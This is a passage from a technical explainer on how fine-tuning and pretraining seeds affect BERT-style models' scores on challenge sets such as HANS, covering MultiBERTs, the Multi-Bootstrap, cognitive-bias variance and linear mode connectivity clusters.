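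The effective number of examples also depends on what is being estimated. In *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), sampling whole documents instead of single sentences reduced the effective size of one set of 1,000 examples by a factor of 3.1 when estimating a cutoff that covers 80% of cases, and by a factor of 1.6 for a cutoff that covers 95%. Likewise, the figure of 130 applies only to estimating how much BERT-base's average HANS score would change with another seed. All 30,000 pairs still help to measure how well one finished model handles the HANS templates.

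### Why the whole-HANS score moves so little

The non-entailed lexical-overlap subset makes up a sixth of HANS, so its standard deviation of 12 points across the 100 runs would give the overall score a standard deviation of 2 points if the other five parts stayed fixed. Those parts add only a little variation because most runs score close to 0% or 100% on them.

Zhou and colleagues measured a somewhat lower standard deviation for BERT-base, 1.51 points. They also trained on SNLI, and an estimate of 1.51 from ten runs is compatible with a true value of 1.0 to 2.8, so the two experiments don't conflict.

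Averaging also hides how few independent examples the subset effectively contains. Given the mean accuracies on its five subcases, the average variance of a single answer is at most about 0.17. Dividing this by the square of 0.12 gives about 12, so for comparing seeds, the subset's 5,000 pairs carry no more information than about 12 independent ones.

### Tests built from templates

Zhou and colleagues attribute the covariance to the use of rules to build the least stable tests. They computed the correlation between predictions for pairs of examples during training and plotted the results as a heat map. The correlations were uniformly low for MNLI, but the HANS map showed distinct square blocks. Each block corresponds to a template, because the file lists the examples template by template. Examples from one of McCoy and colleagues' templates differ mostly in vocabulary, so a run that handles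 one correctly will probably handle many others correctly.

The stress tests are repetitive in other ways. The negation and word-overlap tests keep MNLI's varied sentences, but each test adds the same phrase to the end of every hypothesis, so a run that is sensitive to the phrase is affected on thousands of examples. This is consistent with their effective numbers, which are higher than HANS's and far below MNLI's. But a shared phrase doesn't always have a large effect. The length-mismatch test also adds identical words to every pair, and its effective number is about 2,500.

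The numerical test is the most repetitive. Naik and colleagues took about 2,500 sentences from algebra problems and used rules to write three hypotheses for each. For the entailed one, they changed a number and put "less than" or "more than" in front of it. For the neutral one, they swapped the premise and hypothesis of the entailed pair. A small change in how a run treats "less than" can therefore affect a large share of the test's 7,596 pairs. Zhou and colleagues found almost the same instability on a second set of synthetic quantity questions, but that set adds little evidence because 7,596 of its 8,318 pairs come from this stress test.

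To illustrate highly correlated examples, Zhou and colleagues print the HANS pair with the largest covariance, 0.278:

- "Though the author encouraged the lawyer, the tourist waited." → "The author encouraged the lawyer." (entailment)
- "The lawyer thought that the senators supported the manager." → "The senators supported the manager." (non-entailment)

This illustration is weaker evidence than the heat map. Ten runs can produce a covariance of at most 0.278, which happens when the same five runs get both examples right and the other five get both wrong. Among 450 million pairs, some will reach that value by chance. These two examples also come from different templates and have different labels, so they don't show that a shared template makes answers change together.

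The reading-comprehension part of the study, in which models answer questions about a passage, offers a better comparison. AddSent and AddOneSent are versions of the SQuAD benchmark with a misleading sentence added to the passage. AddSent includes several alternative misleading sentences for many questions, while AddOneSent uses only one. For BERT, the covariance term fell from 0.43 points on AddSent to 0.13 on AddOneSent. By the same arithmetic as before, AddSent's 3,560 questions give the precision of about 1,200 independent ones, and AddOneSent's 1,787 give that of about 1,500. Removing near-duplicates doesn't seem to have reduced precision, although ten runs per set leave a wide margin of error.

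*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) also suggests that the number of templates limits precision. Its mathematics benchmark has 100 templates with 20 versions of each. One model's score in one language has a standard error of 2.29 points, and halving that error would take about 400 templates.

### A challenge set that stays stable

Saha, Nie and Bansal (2020) built *CONJNLI*, a challenge set on *and*, *or*, *but* and *nor* that avoids most of this repetition. They selected Wikipedia sentences with varied grammar and used software to remove, add or replace one of the joined phrases. They discarded ungrammatical results, and two experts labelled the rest. For example, "He is a Worcester resident and a member of the Democratic Party" entails that he is a member of the Democratic Party. But the premise that someone began recording "in 1889 or 1890" does not entail that he began in 1890.

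One study followed Zhou and colleagues' advice, training RoBERTa on MNLI with ten seeds and testing it on the 623 development examples. Mean accuracy was 64.48%, with a standard deviation of 0.59 points. The independent part of that deviation was 0.49 points. The reported covariance part is 0.22 points, although the other two figures imply about 0.33. Either way, independent variation accounts for most of the variance.

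The same arithmetic gives these 623 examples an effective number of about 430, more than three times the HANS figure for BERT-base. ConjNLI is also hard, so low accuracy alone doesn't make a test unstable. The comparison is imperfect because the two studies used different models and training data, and the tests cover different phenomena.

A small test can give similar scores across seeds and still be imprecise. If the 623 examples are a random sample of such sentences, the choice of examples alone gives a standard error of about 1.9 points, three times the spread between seeds.

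### Choosing checkpoints on the challenge data

If part of the instability comes from stopping training at an unlucky moment, a better rule for choosing checkpoints might remove that part. Zhou and colleagues tested this with BERT-base. They put 80% of each challenge set into a selection set and kept 20% for testing. For each run, they chose the best checkpoint by MNLI accuracy and the best by accuracy on the selection set, then compared the two on the remaining 20%.

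| Test set | Mean, chosen on MNLI | Mean, chosen on challenge data | SD, chosen on MNLI | SD, chosen on challenge data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 61.6 | 64.3 | 1.57 | 1.51 |
| Negation | 55.5 | 56.5 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Word overlap | 59.9 | 66.0 | 0.88 | 2.70 |
| Antonyms | 62.9 | 67.2 | 1.60 | 1.83 |
| Numerical reasoning | 41.1 | 48.2 | 3.49 | 2.64 |
| SICK (rewritten image and video captions) | 57.3 | 59.3 | 0.55 | 1.26 |

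Mean accuracy rose on eleven of the twelve challenge sets, by as much as 7 points on numerical reasoning. The standard deviation fell on five sets and rose on seven, but most of these changes are within the error of a ten-run estimate. With ten runs, one standard deviation has to be roughly twice another for the difference to be distinguishable from that error. Only word overlap and SICK changed by about that much, and the standard deviation rose on both.

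The new rule had an advantage, because the selection and test portions came from the same set and contained very similar examples. A researcher would have no such data for an unforeseen weakness. Even with this advantage, the new rule did not make the runs agree. Zhou and colleagues conclude that different seeds produce models that really behave differently on these tests, and that simple changes to the data or the model are unlikely to remove the difference. They also warn against treating the higher means as benchmark results, since a model can easily overfit a challenge set.

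### Whether covariance is an explanation

The decomposition is an identity that holds for any model and test set, so a large covariance term alone is not evidence for a particular cause. The average variance of a single answer is about the same on HANS and MNLI, which rules out the explanation that each HANS answer is unusually unstable. It is still unclear why the answers change together.

Test examples may change together because many are near-duplicates, which a model treats the same way, so one change is counted many times. The seed may also alter something general in the model, such as how strongly it associates word overlap with entailment, and so affect examples that have little else in common. Zhou and colleagues emphasize the first explanation but allow for both. They describe models as unstable on constructions they have not properly learned, with the similarity of the examples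 amplifying the effect.

The 100 BERT runs can be used to estimate how much each account contributes on the non-entailed lexical-overlap subset. Scores on this subset had a standard deviation of 12 points across runs. It would have been about 6 if the five subcases had varied independently, so repetition within a template can account for less than a third of the variance. The rest comes from different constructions improving or worsening in the same runs. These constructions share a vocabulary, and their hypotheses use only words from the premise, but their grammatical structures differ.

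The two accounts also predict different results for a larger test. If near-duplicates cause the covariance, writing hundreds of new templates for the overlap heuristic should steadily reduce the spread between runs. If the seed changes a model's general reliance on overlap, the spread should fall at first and then level off, because the same change would affect every new template. Zhou and colleagues recommend more varied challenge sets but did not run this experiment. ConjNLI doesn't distinguish the two accounts either, because it mixes entailed and non-entailed pairs, so a run that answers "entailment" more readily gains on some examples and loses on others. On HANS such gains are small, because BERT already gets nearly all the entailed pairs right.

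Zhou and colleagues ask researchers to report the independent variance and the covariance alongside the mean. How to read these two terms depends on why test examples change together. The paper suggests treating a high covariance as a sign that many examples look similar to the model, and a low independent variance as a sign of stable predictions. Stable predictions can still be wrong, so a low independent variance has to be read together with the mean accuracy. ESIM's predictions on HANS are very stable, but nearly all of them are "entailment".

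## Repeating pretraining as well as fine-tuning

McCoy et al. and Zhou et al. changed only the fine-tuning seed, so neither team could observe the effect of the pretraining seed. McCoy et al. guessed that separately pretrained models would vary more. Testing this requires several copies of BERT that differ only in their pretraining seed, and teams led by Google researchers have produced two such sets.

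### Five checkpoints, twenty runs each

The first set of models comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). The team pretrained BERT-large five times, changing only the seed, and fine-tuned each checkpoint on MNLI 20 times. The 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on matched MNLI data. That range is about as narrow as the 1.2 points McCoy and colleagues found with a single checkpoint of the smaller BERT.

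The team then tested the models on HANS and the stress tests and computed two statistics for each test set:

| Test set | F statistic | Rank correlation with MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HANS | 4.95 | 0.07 |
| Word overlap | 9.99 | 0.08 |
| Negation | 19.62 | 0.17 |

The F statistic measures how much more the five checkpoints' average scores differ than they would if the pretraining seed had no effect. They would still differ a little in that case, because each is an average of only 20 noisy runs. F would then average about 1, and with this design it would exceed 2.5 by chance about 5% of the time. All three values are well above 2.5.

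The rank correlation measures whether models that do better on MNLI also do better on the challenge set. It is 1 if the two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. With 100 independent models, chance alone often produces values up to about 0.2 in either direction, so none of the three correlations is clearly different from zero. Even if the measured values were accurate, they would be of little use for choosing a model. The model with the best MNLI accuracy out of 100 would be expected to score less than half a standard deviation above average on the negation test, and about a fifth of a standard deviation above average on the other two.

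### Underspecification

The paper uses these results as an example of a general problem. In the journal version, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) define a machine learning pipeline as the full procedure for training and validating a predictor, and call it underspecified when it can return many distinct predictors with equivalently strong test performance. The word "distinct", missing from the 2020 wording, matters because 100 models that behave identically would be no cause for concern. The problem arises when the models differ on inputs unlike the test data and validation gives no reason to prefer one over another.

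The BERT-large results easily meet the first condition because a one-point range on MNLI is too small to matter for most purposes. For validation, the rank correlations suggest that MNLI accuracy is a poor guide to which models handle the challenge sets well.

The F statistics are weaker evidence that the models behave differently, because F is a ratio. It could be 20 even if the fine-tuning noise and the differences between checkpoints were both a tenth of a point. The size of the differences has to be measured from the scores. The wide range of scores that McCoy and colleagues found on the non-entailed lexical-overlap subset already shows underspecification with one checkpoint. The F statistics show that the pretraining seed is a second source of underspecification, since the five pretrainings led to systematically different behavior on the challenge sets.

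D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural mismatch between the training data and the data the model is used on. A mismatch can make every model from a pipeline fail, while underspecification makes the outcome depend on arbitrary choices. On HANS, all of McCoy and colleagues' models failed on passives, which fits a mismatch rather than underspecification, but their results on subject-object swaps varied widely, which suggests underspecification.

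Whether a pipeline is underspecified also depends on its data. When Min and colleagues added swapped pairs to MNLI, all of their runs learned to handle swaps. A validation set with enough such pairs would have let researchers tell good runs from bad ones without changing the training data. The BERT-large results therefore show that MNLI, when used for both training and validation, doesn't determine how BERT handles swaps, but they don't establish that BERT is inherently unpredictable.

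### From F statistics to variance shares

An F of 19.62 seems to suggest that pretraining matters about twenty times as much as fine-tuning on the negation test. It doesn't, because F grows with the number of runs per checkpoint. To compare the two sources directly, write the score of run *j* from checkpoint *i* as

score = μ + aᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here μ is the average over all possible pretrainings and fine-tunings, aᵢ is the checkpoint's deviation from μ, and eᵢⱼ is the individual run's deviation from its checkpoint's average. The checkpoint effects aᵢ have variance σ²_P, and the run effects eᵢⱼ have variance σ²_F.

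The numerator of F is 20 times the variance of the five checkpoint averages. Each average contains the checkpoint's own effect plus the mean of 20 run effects, so its variance is σ²_P + σ²_F/20. Multiplying by 20 gives 20σ²_P + σ²_F. The denominator is the average variance among runs of the same checkpoint, which estimates σ²_F. Dividing one by the other gives

F ≈ 1 + 20 × σ²_P/σ²_F, so σ²_P/σ²_F ≈ (F − 1)/20

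| Test set | Pretraining variance ÷ fine-tuning variance | 95% interval for the ratio | Pretraining's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 0.20 | 0.03 to 2.0 | 16% |
| Word overlap | 0.45 | 0.12 to 4.1 | 31% |
| Negation | 0.93 | 0.29 to 8.1 | 48% |

The pretraining seed contributes about as much variance as the fine-tuning seed on the negation test, but only about a fifth as much on HANS. If each run started from its own pretraining instead of a shared checkpoint, the standard deviation would grow by a factor of √(1 + r), where r is the ratio of pretraining variance to fine-tuning variance. That is an increase of 9% on HANS, 20% on word overlap and 39% on negation. McCoy and colleagues' guess therefore seems right, though the increase on HANS is modest.

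The intervals, which assume normally distributed scores, are wide because the experiment includes only five pretrained checkpoints. Fine-tuning each one another thousand times would hardly narrow them. The intervals also overlap so much that the experiment can't establish whether the negation test is really more sensitive to pretraining than HANS is.

The text of the 2020 paper describes F as the variance between pretrainings relative to the variance within them, but the table caption describes the reverse. The text must be right. If the caption were correct, an F of 19.62 would mean that the five checkpoint averages were much closer together than the averages of five random groups of 20 runs usually are. Random groups come that close only about once in 200 tries, and a real effect of pretraining would push the averages apart.

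### Why more runs of one checkpoint stop helping

The same two variances determine how precisely an experiment measures the average behavior of a pretraining procedure. With P checkpoints and R fine-tuning runs from each, the variance of the overall mean is

Var(mean) = σ²_P/P + σ²_F/(P × R)

Adding fine-tuning runs reduces only the second term, so the variance can't fall below σ²_P/P, which equals σ²_P when there is only one checkpoint.

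On the negation test, where σ²_P is 0.93 times σ²_F, the mean of five runs from one checkpoint has a variance of 0.93 + 1/5 = 1.13 times σ²_F. Using a hundred runs from that checkpoint takes twenty times as much fine-tuning but lowers the variance by only a sixth, to 0.93 + 1/100 = 0.94 times σ²_F. With five runs that each start from a different checkpoint, the variance would be 0.39 times σ²_F.

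| Design | Runs in total | HANS | Word overlap | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 checkpoint, 5 runs | 5 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 1.13 |
| 1 checkpoint, 100 runs | 100 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| 5 checkpoints, 1 run each | 5 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| 5 checkpoints, 20 runs each | 100 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The figures are multiples of the fine-tuning variance on each test, so they can be compared down a column but not across a row. They are also uncertain because the ratios are. If the true ratio for HANS were 0.03, the low end of its interval, 100 runs from one checkpoint would give a much more precise estimate than five runs, one from each of five checkpoints.

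The floor set by σ²_P, the variance between pretraining runs, matters only for claims about BERT as a method, meaning its architecture, data and training objective, because the published checkpoint is one sample of what that method produces. A researcher who wants to know how the published checkpoint behaves after fine-tuning on MNLI can ignore σ²_P, because that checkpoint is the object of study, and 100 fine-tuning runs answer the question precisely.

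In McCoy and colleagues' 100 fine-tuning runs of one BERT-base checkpoint, accuracy on the non-entailed lexical-overlap subset had a standard deviation of 12 points, so their mean has a standard error of 1.2 points as an estimate for that checkpoint. If the variance ratio of 0.20 from BERT-large on all of HANS also holds for BERT-base on this subset, separate pretrainings would add a standard deviation of about 5.4 points (12 × √0.20). The standard error for BERT-base in general would then be about 5.5 points, or about 2 or 17 points at the two ends of the interval for the ratio.

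The same reasoning applies when a study compares a smaller and a larger model using one published checkpoint of each, and it affects how many runs the comparison needs.

### MultiBERTs

Twenty-five pretrainings give a much more precise estimate of the pretraining variance than five. The 95% interval for the variance of the checkpoint averages runs from 0.6 to 1.9 times the estimate with 25 checkpoints, and from 0.4 to 8.3 times with five.

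*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) released 25 copies of BERT-base that differ in their starting weights and in the order of the pretraining data. Each copy took about 4.5 days to pretrain on 16 TPU chips, or 1,728 TPU-hours. The paper also released 28 intermediate checkpoints for each of five copies, so researchers can follow how a model changes during pretraining.

The copies are close to the original BERT but not identical. The original pretraining text is no longer available, so the team used a newer collection of books and Wikipedia assembled in the same way. They also doubled the number of training steps to two million, because models trained for one million steps scored lower than the original on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks that includes MNLI. On most tasks the original checkpoint scores within the range of the 25 copies. It beats all of them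 at recognising duplicate questions and scores below them on the SQuAD reading-comprehension test. McCoy and colleagues started from the same kind of original checkpoint, bert-base-uncased, so their results may describe a somewhat unusual BERT.

Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned each copy five times on every task and measured how often two models with different fine-tuning seeds gave the same answer. They compared pairs with the same pretraining seed to pairs with different pretraining seeds.

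| Test set | Agreement, same pretraining | Agreement, different pretraining | Pretraining's share of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 93.6% | 90.1% | 35% |
| HANS, all pairs | 92.2% | 88.1% | 34% |
| HANS, non-entailed pairs | 88.3% | 81.9% | 35% |
| RTE | 74.3% | 73.0% | 5% |

The 93.6% for MNLI is close to the 93.1% that McCoy and colleagues found among their runs. The last column is calculated from the other two. Two models from different pretrainings disagree on 18.1% of the non-entailed HANS pairs, and two from the same pretraining disagree on 11.7%. The difference of 6.4 points is about 35% of the 18.1%. For a single answer, the rate at which two randomly chosen models disagree is proportional to the variance, so pretraining also accounts for about 35% of the variance of a typical answer.

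That share is almost the same on MNLI as on HANS, so the pretraining seed doesn't seem to have a special effect on answers to HANS. The inter-example covariance, however, is much larger on HANS. RTE, a much smaller entailment dataset, is an exception because fine-tuning on it is so noisy that the choice of checkpoint hardly matters.

Sellam and colleagues also report that accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS can vary by nearly 20 points depending on the pretraining seed. This figure is harder to interpret than the agreement rates. McCoy and colleagues' published results imply a standard deviation of roughly 4 to 6 points on that half for runs from one checkpoint. With 125 runs, fine-tuning alone could produce a gap of 20 points or more between the best and the worst. If the 20 points instead compare checkpoints' averages over five runs, the gap is about twice what fine-tuning alone would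 produce.

### The Multi-Bootstrap

Bootstrapping is a standard way to estimate how much a result would vary if someone repeated an experiment with new data. It draws many samples from the existing data, with replacement, and recomputes the result for each one. Language-model researchers usually resample test examples. The Multi-Bootstrap, which Sellam and colleagues released with their models, resamples both test examples and pretraining seeds.

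It starts from a table of predictions with one row per test example and one column per seed. A single round has four steps:

1. Draw as many rows as the table has, at random and with replacement, so that some examples appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw as many columns as the table has in the same way.
3. Compute the score of each drawn column on the drawn rows.
4. Average these scores over the drawn columns.

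After 1,000 rounds, the spread of the averages estimates the uncertainty of the original result. If each checkpoint has several fine-tuning runs, the procedure averages them instead of drawing them separately. It still accounts for fine-tuning noise, because the average of R runs from one checkpoint has variance σ²_P + σ²_F/R. Dividing this variance by the number of checkpoints gives the formula above for the variance of a mean.

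To compare two methods, the procedure computes the difference between them in every round. The p-value for the hypothesis that the new method is no better is the fraction of rounds in which the new method performs worse. How to draw the seeds depends on the experiment.

In a paired design, each checkpoint of one method has a counterpart in the other. For example, a researcher might take 25 checkpoints and compare each one with a modified version. Every round of the comparison uses the same seeds and examples for both methods. A checkpoint that does unusually well on the test usually still does well after the modification, so much of the pretraining variance cancels in the difference between the methods.

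In an unpaired design, the two models' checkpoints have no counterparts, as when BERT-base is compared with BERT-large, which has a different architecture. The procedure then draws seeds separately for each method but still uses the same test examples for both. Seed effects don't cancel in the comparison, so the estimated uncertainty is usually larger. If one side has only a single published checkpoint, Sellam and colleagues recommend computing a confidence interval for the other side and reporting where the single score falls. They advise interpreting such results conservatively, because it is unknown how much the single model's score would have varied.

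Their comparison of pretraining for one million and two million steps shows the value of pairing. Five copies were available in both versions. Average MNLI accuracy rose from 83.7% to 84.4% with longer pretraining. The estimated distributions of the two averages overlap considerably, but the difference was positive in nearly every round, giving a p-value below 0.001. For RTE, a similar gain of 1.1 points had a p-value of 0.141.

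Five seeds are few for a bootstrap. Drawing with replacement from n values underestimates the variance of their mean by a fraction 1/n on average, which is 20% for five seeds and 4% for 25. The proof that the Multi-Bootstrap works also assumes large numbers of both seeds and examples.

The method also depends on choosing sensibly what counts as one test example. For HANS, sampling whole templates would be safer than sampling individual pairs if the claim is meant to cover other sentence structures.

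### A gender-bias experiment with three p-values

Sellam and colleagues demonstrate the method on coreference resolution, which here means working out whom or what a pronoun refers to. The Winogender test contains 720 sentences about 60 occupations, such as doctor and nurse, with male, female and neutral pronouns. For each occupation, a score measures how far the system favors one gender. The overall bias is the correlation between these scores and US employment statistics for the same occupations. A correlation near 0 means the system doesn't follow the real-world gender balance of jobs.

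The team trained five coreference systems on top of each of the 25 BERT copies. The bias correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pretraining seed. The averages over each copy's five systems had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with only 0.05 for averages over random groups of five systems, regardless of copy. Pretraining therefore accounts for most of the variance, at least about two thirds after allowing for rounding. That is a larger share than the BERT-large results suggest for the NLI tests. One likely reason is that the team kept BERT's weights fixed here and trained only a small network on top, so the second-stage seed could affect less.

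The experiment tested whether counterfactual data augmentation reduces the bias. This method swaps some male and female pronouns in the pretraining text, which should weaken the link between pronouns and occupations. In one version, the team pretrained all 25 copies for another 50,000 steps on the altered text. In the other, they pretrained 25 new models on it from scratch.

The first version could use a paired comparison. The average bias correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001), while accuracy barely changed. The scores of the original and modified models overlap, so a researcher with one of each could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

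The comparison between the two versions had to be unpaired. The models pretrained from scratch had a lower bias, about 0.19 against 0.26. Whether that difference is statistically significant depends on what the bootstrap draws:

| What the bootstrap draws | Difference in bias | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seeds only | −0.070 | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | −0.067 | 0.053 |
| Both | −0.064 | 0.132 |

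Drawing only seeds tests whether the difference would persist with other checkpoints on the same 60 occupations, and it very probably would. To test whether it would persist for the same checkpoints on other occupations, one draws only occupations. The claim that pretraining from scratch reduces gender bias in general requires drawing both, and the evidence for that claim is weak.

If the bootstrap differences are roughly normal, the p-values correspond to standard errors of about 0.027 for seeds, 0.041 for occupations and 0.057 for both. Occupations contribute more uncertainty than seeds. Even with an unlimited number of pretrainings, the standard error would stay near 0.041 and the p-value would be about 0.06. A limited test set therefore restricts how small the standard error can get, just as a limited number of checkpoints does.

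The proof covers only scores that are averages over test examples, such as accuracy. The bias measure is a correlation, and Sellam and colleagues conjecture but do not prove that the method extends to measures of that general type.

### Cognitive biases in larger models

Repeating pretraining 25 times was feasible for BERT-base but is much harder to justify for models with billions of parameters. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning in such models without pretraining any. They tested 32 cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgment that psychologists first described in people, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a later estimate. A bias score compares a model's answers to a neutral question with its answers to a version designed to trigger the bias,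 and ranges from −1 to 1.

Itzhak and colleagues used two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two sets of instruction data, Tulu-2 and Flan. OLMo had originally been fine-tuned on one of these sets and T5 on the other. They fine-tuned both models on both sets, with three seeds per combination, which gave 12 models. To save computation, they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

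The table below gives the scores for the three seeds on some of the biases, along with accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Measure | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.14, −0.26, −0.20 | −0.31, −0.31, −0.06 | 0.09, 0.10, 0.06 | 0.09, 0.11, 0.11 |
| Certainty effect | −0.15, −0.02, 0.16 | 0.00, −0.06, −0.15 | −0.07, 0.12, 0.16 | 0.25, −0.01, 0.11 |
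| In-group bias | 0.04, 0.35, 0.02 | 0.42, 0.11, 0.40 | 0.36, 0.39, 0.71 | −0.04, −0.08, 0.67 |
| Status-quo bias | −0.53, −0.44, 0.27 | 0.02, 0.03, −0.02 | 0.04, −0.04, −0.06 | −0.01, 0.05, 0.52 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.45, 0.46, 0.45 | 0.47, 0.47, 0.47 | 0.48, 0.46, 0.47 | 0.51, 0.51, 0.51 |

The pattern resembles the one in BERT. Seeds that give almost the same MMLU accuracy can give very different bias scores, and on status-quo bias one OLMo run goes in the opposite direction from the other two. Averaged over all 32 biases, the standard deviation across seeds was between 0.08 and 0.13, depending on the model and the data. For OLMo on Tulu-2 it was 0.10, about as large as the average size of the bias, 0.11. Itzhak and colleagues call this variability moderate. They compared it with the variation in MMLU's 17 subject categories, which was only slightly smaller, rather than with overall MMLU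 accuracy.

To see what shapes the biases apart from the seed, the researchers treated each model's scores as a point in space and checked which models lay close together. Models with different pretraining were on average 12% farther apart than models with the same pretraining, while models with different instruction data were 4% farther apart than models with the same instruction data. Six models that other groups had built from Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same tendency. The effect of pretraining was clearest for belief bias on valid arguments, where all six OLMo models scored below zero and all six T5 models scored above zero, whichever instruction data they were trained on.

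Itzhak and colleagues conclude that cognitive biases come mainly from pretraining and that the fine-tuning seed adds only mild fluctuations. The comparison between pretraining and instruction data supports the first claim, at least for these models. The second claim is less secure, because three seeds give a poor estimate of a standard deviation and a 12% difference in distance leaves a lot of variation within each group. Even when they averaged the three seeds or took the majority direction, the result did not match the original fully fine-tuned model on about a third of the biases.

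OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, size and training text, so comparing them is more like comparing BERT with RoBERTa than comparing two of the MultiBERTs. This comparison can't show how much the biases of two copies of OLMo would differ if they were pretrained with different seeds. Itzhak and colleagues note that pretraining models from scratch could strengthen their claims, and that they didn't do so because of the cost.

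## Whether runs that behave differently occupy different regions of weight space

McCoy and colleagues suggested that their 100 runs varied because the loss surface has many separate local minima, but they did not examine the surface. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) examined it by measuring the loss along straight lines between the weights of pairs of the same 100 models. The models fell into two groups, and the loss was higher along lines between the groups than along lines within them.

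### Straight lines between models

All 100 models have the same 110 million weights with different values, so any two of them, A and B, are two points in one space. The models on the line between them are

θ_α = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, with α between 0 and 1

where θ stands for the whole list of weights. If one weight is 0.2 in A and 0.6 in B, it is 0.4 in the model halfway between them. Nobody trained that halfway model, but it is a complete network with a loss of its own. If the loss doesn't rise anywhere along the line, the two models have linear mode connectivity.

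The barrier height is the largest amount by which the loss L on the line exceeds a straight-line blend of the two end losses:

BH(θ_A, θ_B) = max over α of [L(θ_α) − (αL(θ_A) + (1 − α)L(θ_B))]

This measure can miss a hump that lies between two dips. Juneja and colleagues therefore introduced the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier height on any stretch of the line:

CG(θ_A, θ_B) = max over γ and β of BH(θ_γ, θ_β), with γ and β between 0 and 1

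The table shows both measures for three invented pairs of models, with the loss at five points along each line.

| Pair | A | ¼ of the way | ½ | ¾ | B | Barrier height | Convexity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One valley | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain barrier | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Hump between dips | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.07 |

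For the second pair, the loss at the midpoint is 0.62 and the average loss of the two ends is 0.48, a difference of 0.14. For the third pair, the loss never exceeds 0.50, so the barrier height is zero. But between the quarter and three-quarter points it rises to 0.48, while the average loss at those two points is 0.41. The convexity gap includes this hump because Juneja and colleagues wanted to know whether two models could reach the same low point by moving downhill in a straight line.

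A curved path of low loss can connect two models even when there is a barrier on the straight line between them. The team easily found such paths, with nearly constant MNLI loss, between a model that did well on HANS and one that did badly. Loss on the non-entailed lexical-overlap subset did rise along those paths. The local-minima conjecture therefore holds only in a weaker form, in which the groups are separated along straight lines but belong to one connected region of low loss.

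Barriers can also arise between two networks that compute the same function but order their internal units differently, because averaging their weights then produces a poor model. Juneja and colleagues searched for a reordering that would align the models better and found none, though they could have missed one.

### Two clusters among the 100 models

The team first compared the five best and five worst models on the non-entailed lexical-overlap subset. The good models were connected to one another, and so were the poor ones, but lines between good and poor models tended to cross a barrier. On lines between two poor models, the HANS loss was much lower in the middle than at the ends, so that region contains better models than training found. Accuracy on HANS improved less consistently than the loss.

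They then measured the convexity gap for every pair of the 100 models, using 11 points on the line between the two models and 512 examples from the MNLI validation set. A clustering algorithm sorted the models into two groups, with small gaps between models in the same group.

| | Larger cluster (88 runs) | Smaller cluster (12 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI accuracy, mean | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| MNLI accuracy, standard deviation | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
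| Non-entailed lexical overlap, mean | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| Non-entailed lexical overlap, standard deviation | 11.0 points | 3.3 points |

The best model in the smaller cluster scored only about 16% on the lexical-overlap subset of HANS. The clustering algorithm had no access to HANS, so the MNLI loss surface alone contains information about how a model will behave on it. Convexity gaps computed on the training data also predicted HANS scores.

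Juneja and colleagues considered whether sharpness could explain the result instead. Sharpness is how much the loss can rise when the weights move a tiny distance in the worst direction, and some researchers have associated flat minima with better generalization. A model's position relative to the centers of the two clusters predicted its HANS score clearly better than its sharpness did. When the team measured distance by barrier height, the correlation with HANS accuracy was −0.49. Using the convexity gap, they found a correlation of −0.65 with half the examples and a stronger one with all of them.

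Euclidean distance between the weights also produced very clear clusters. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that this distance, rather than the barriers, might determine a model's strategy. As evidence that the two measures aren't interchangeable, they found that distance rises more steeply with the convexity gap within a cluster than between clusters, though the division wasn't sharp.

### The larger cluster has its own shortcut

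Juneja and colleagues call the models in the larger cluster "generalizing" and those in the smaller one "heuristic". The first label overstates how well the larger cluster generalizes, because its models get 70% of the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs wrong. They also favor a different shortcut. Models that do well on the non-entailed constituent pairs, such as the premise "The lawyers resigned, or the artist slept" with the hypothesis "The artist slept", tend to belong to the smaller cluster. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models in the larger cluster learn heuristics that require some awareness of sentence structure, while those in the smaller one treat a sentence as an unordered set of words.

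The models in the smaller cluster can't literally be looking only at word overlap, because such a model would also answer "entailment" for the constituent pairs and get them all wrong. They may respond to individual words such as *or* and *unless*, which would help them on these pairs without any grammar, but Juneja and colleagues did not test this. Juneja and colleagues conjecture that models that avoid the constituent heuristic have failed to learn syntax, since accuracy on those pairs falls as accuracy on MNLI rises.

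### Differences on ordinary data

The 100 models differ more on MNLI than their narrow range of scores suggests. The cluster means are 0.5 points apart, which is only about 49 of the 9,815 development pairs but 2.5 times the standard deviation within the larger cluster. On the lexical-overlap subset of HANS, the gap is 1.9 times that cluster's standard deviation, so by this measure the clusters differ more clearly on MNLI.

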